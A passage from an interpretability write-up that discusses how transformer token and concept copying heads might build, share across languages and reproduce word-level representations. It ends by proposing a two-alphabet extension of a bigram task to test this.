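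### What the extended model leaves unexplained

**How several tokens become one vector.** A token head can copy "waxwing" one token at a time, first w, then ax, then wing. A concept head reads a single vector for the whole word, which an earlier part of the model has to build. Attention can bring w and ax to the position of wing, where a thresholded feed-forward unit, like those for pairs of tokens, can detect all three. The tags would also have to mark how far back each token was, or the unit could not distinguish different orders.

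This shows that the components are sufficient, but not how training determines which token sequences get a unit. The model must also turn the vector back into w, ax and wing in the right order, which requires keeping track of how much of the word it has already written, but the simplified model does neither.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* points to a possible connection with exact copying, noting that previous-token heads may form because they help a model assemble words from their pieces. In the paper's experiment, inserting the output of a trained model's early layers into an untrained copy raised the highest prefix-matching score in the later, random layers from 0.076 to 0.122. Information about previous tokens can therefore produce a weak tendency to match repeats even before the later layers are trained.

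**How languages come to share representations.** The similarity of the words that follow "grey" and "gray" can explain why the two get similar embeddings. It can't explain why "flocon" and "flake" would, because French words usually follow the first and English words the second. Their shared representation probably develops in deeper layers, where the model combines information from many words, or from texts that place translations side by side. Other studies cited by Feucht and colleagues support shared representations of concepts, but one of them argues that these representations are biased toward English for some tasks.

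Exact copying is the only way to reproduce a random string, while a head that carries meanings can help whenever a text returns to the same idea in different words. Both abilities are useful for ordinary text, but that does not explain why they end up in mostly different heads. One possible reason is that a narrow head has limited room for both the spelling and the meaning of every word. None of the experiments tested this by varying the size of the heads, and the overlap in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b shows that complete separation is not necessary.

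### Whether these are still associative memories

On one reading, fuzzy and semantic copying use the same mechanism as the simplified model, but the inputs are learned features of words instead of random vectors for tokens. The head still compares a query with stored keys, attends to the best match and applies a linear map to what is stored there. The word-arithmetic results support this reading, as does the fact that the patched outputs of concept heads carry a word's meaning into another language. The same mechanism is also enough to explain the worked example of "gray" and "grey".

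The other reading is that this description leaves out most of what needs explaining. Once a model has a single vector for the meaning of "waxwing", copying it is easy. The difficult steps are building that vector, sharing it across languages and turning it back into tokens, and the simplified model contains none of them. Its account of training doesn't transfer easily either, because the three-step theorem doesn't cover two ways that concept heads may form. Feucht and colleagues found that some may begin as token heads, and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found that they can form when exact copying is weak.

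The first reading is better supported as a description of what the heads do after training. It is a much weaker explanation of how they arise, because it assumes the features already exist. A recall score for a concept head would have the same problem, because neither the input nor the output embeddings provide the vectors that represent meanings.

A small extension of the bigram task could show how much the features contribute. Each of its 65 characters could have a second form in another alphabet, for a total of 130 tokens. In some training sequences, the model would see a trigger's output in one alphabet and have to reproduce it in the other. Ten characters would appear only in sequences that use a single alphabet.

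With frozen orthogonal embeddings, the simplified model could learn to convert the other 55 characters by storing each pair. It should fail on the ten it had never converted, because no gradient step would have stored those pairs. If a fully trained small transformer succeeded on them, it would have to use features shared by the two alphabets. Comparing models with different numbers of layers would show how much depth these features require, and intermediate checkpoints would show whether they appear before or after exact copying.
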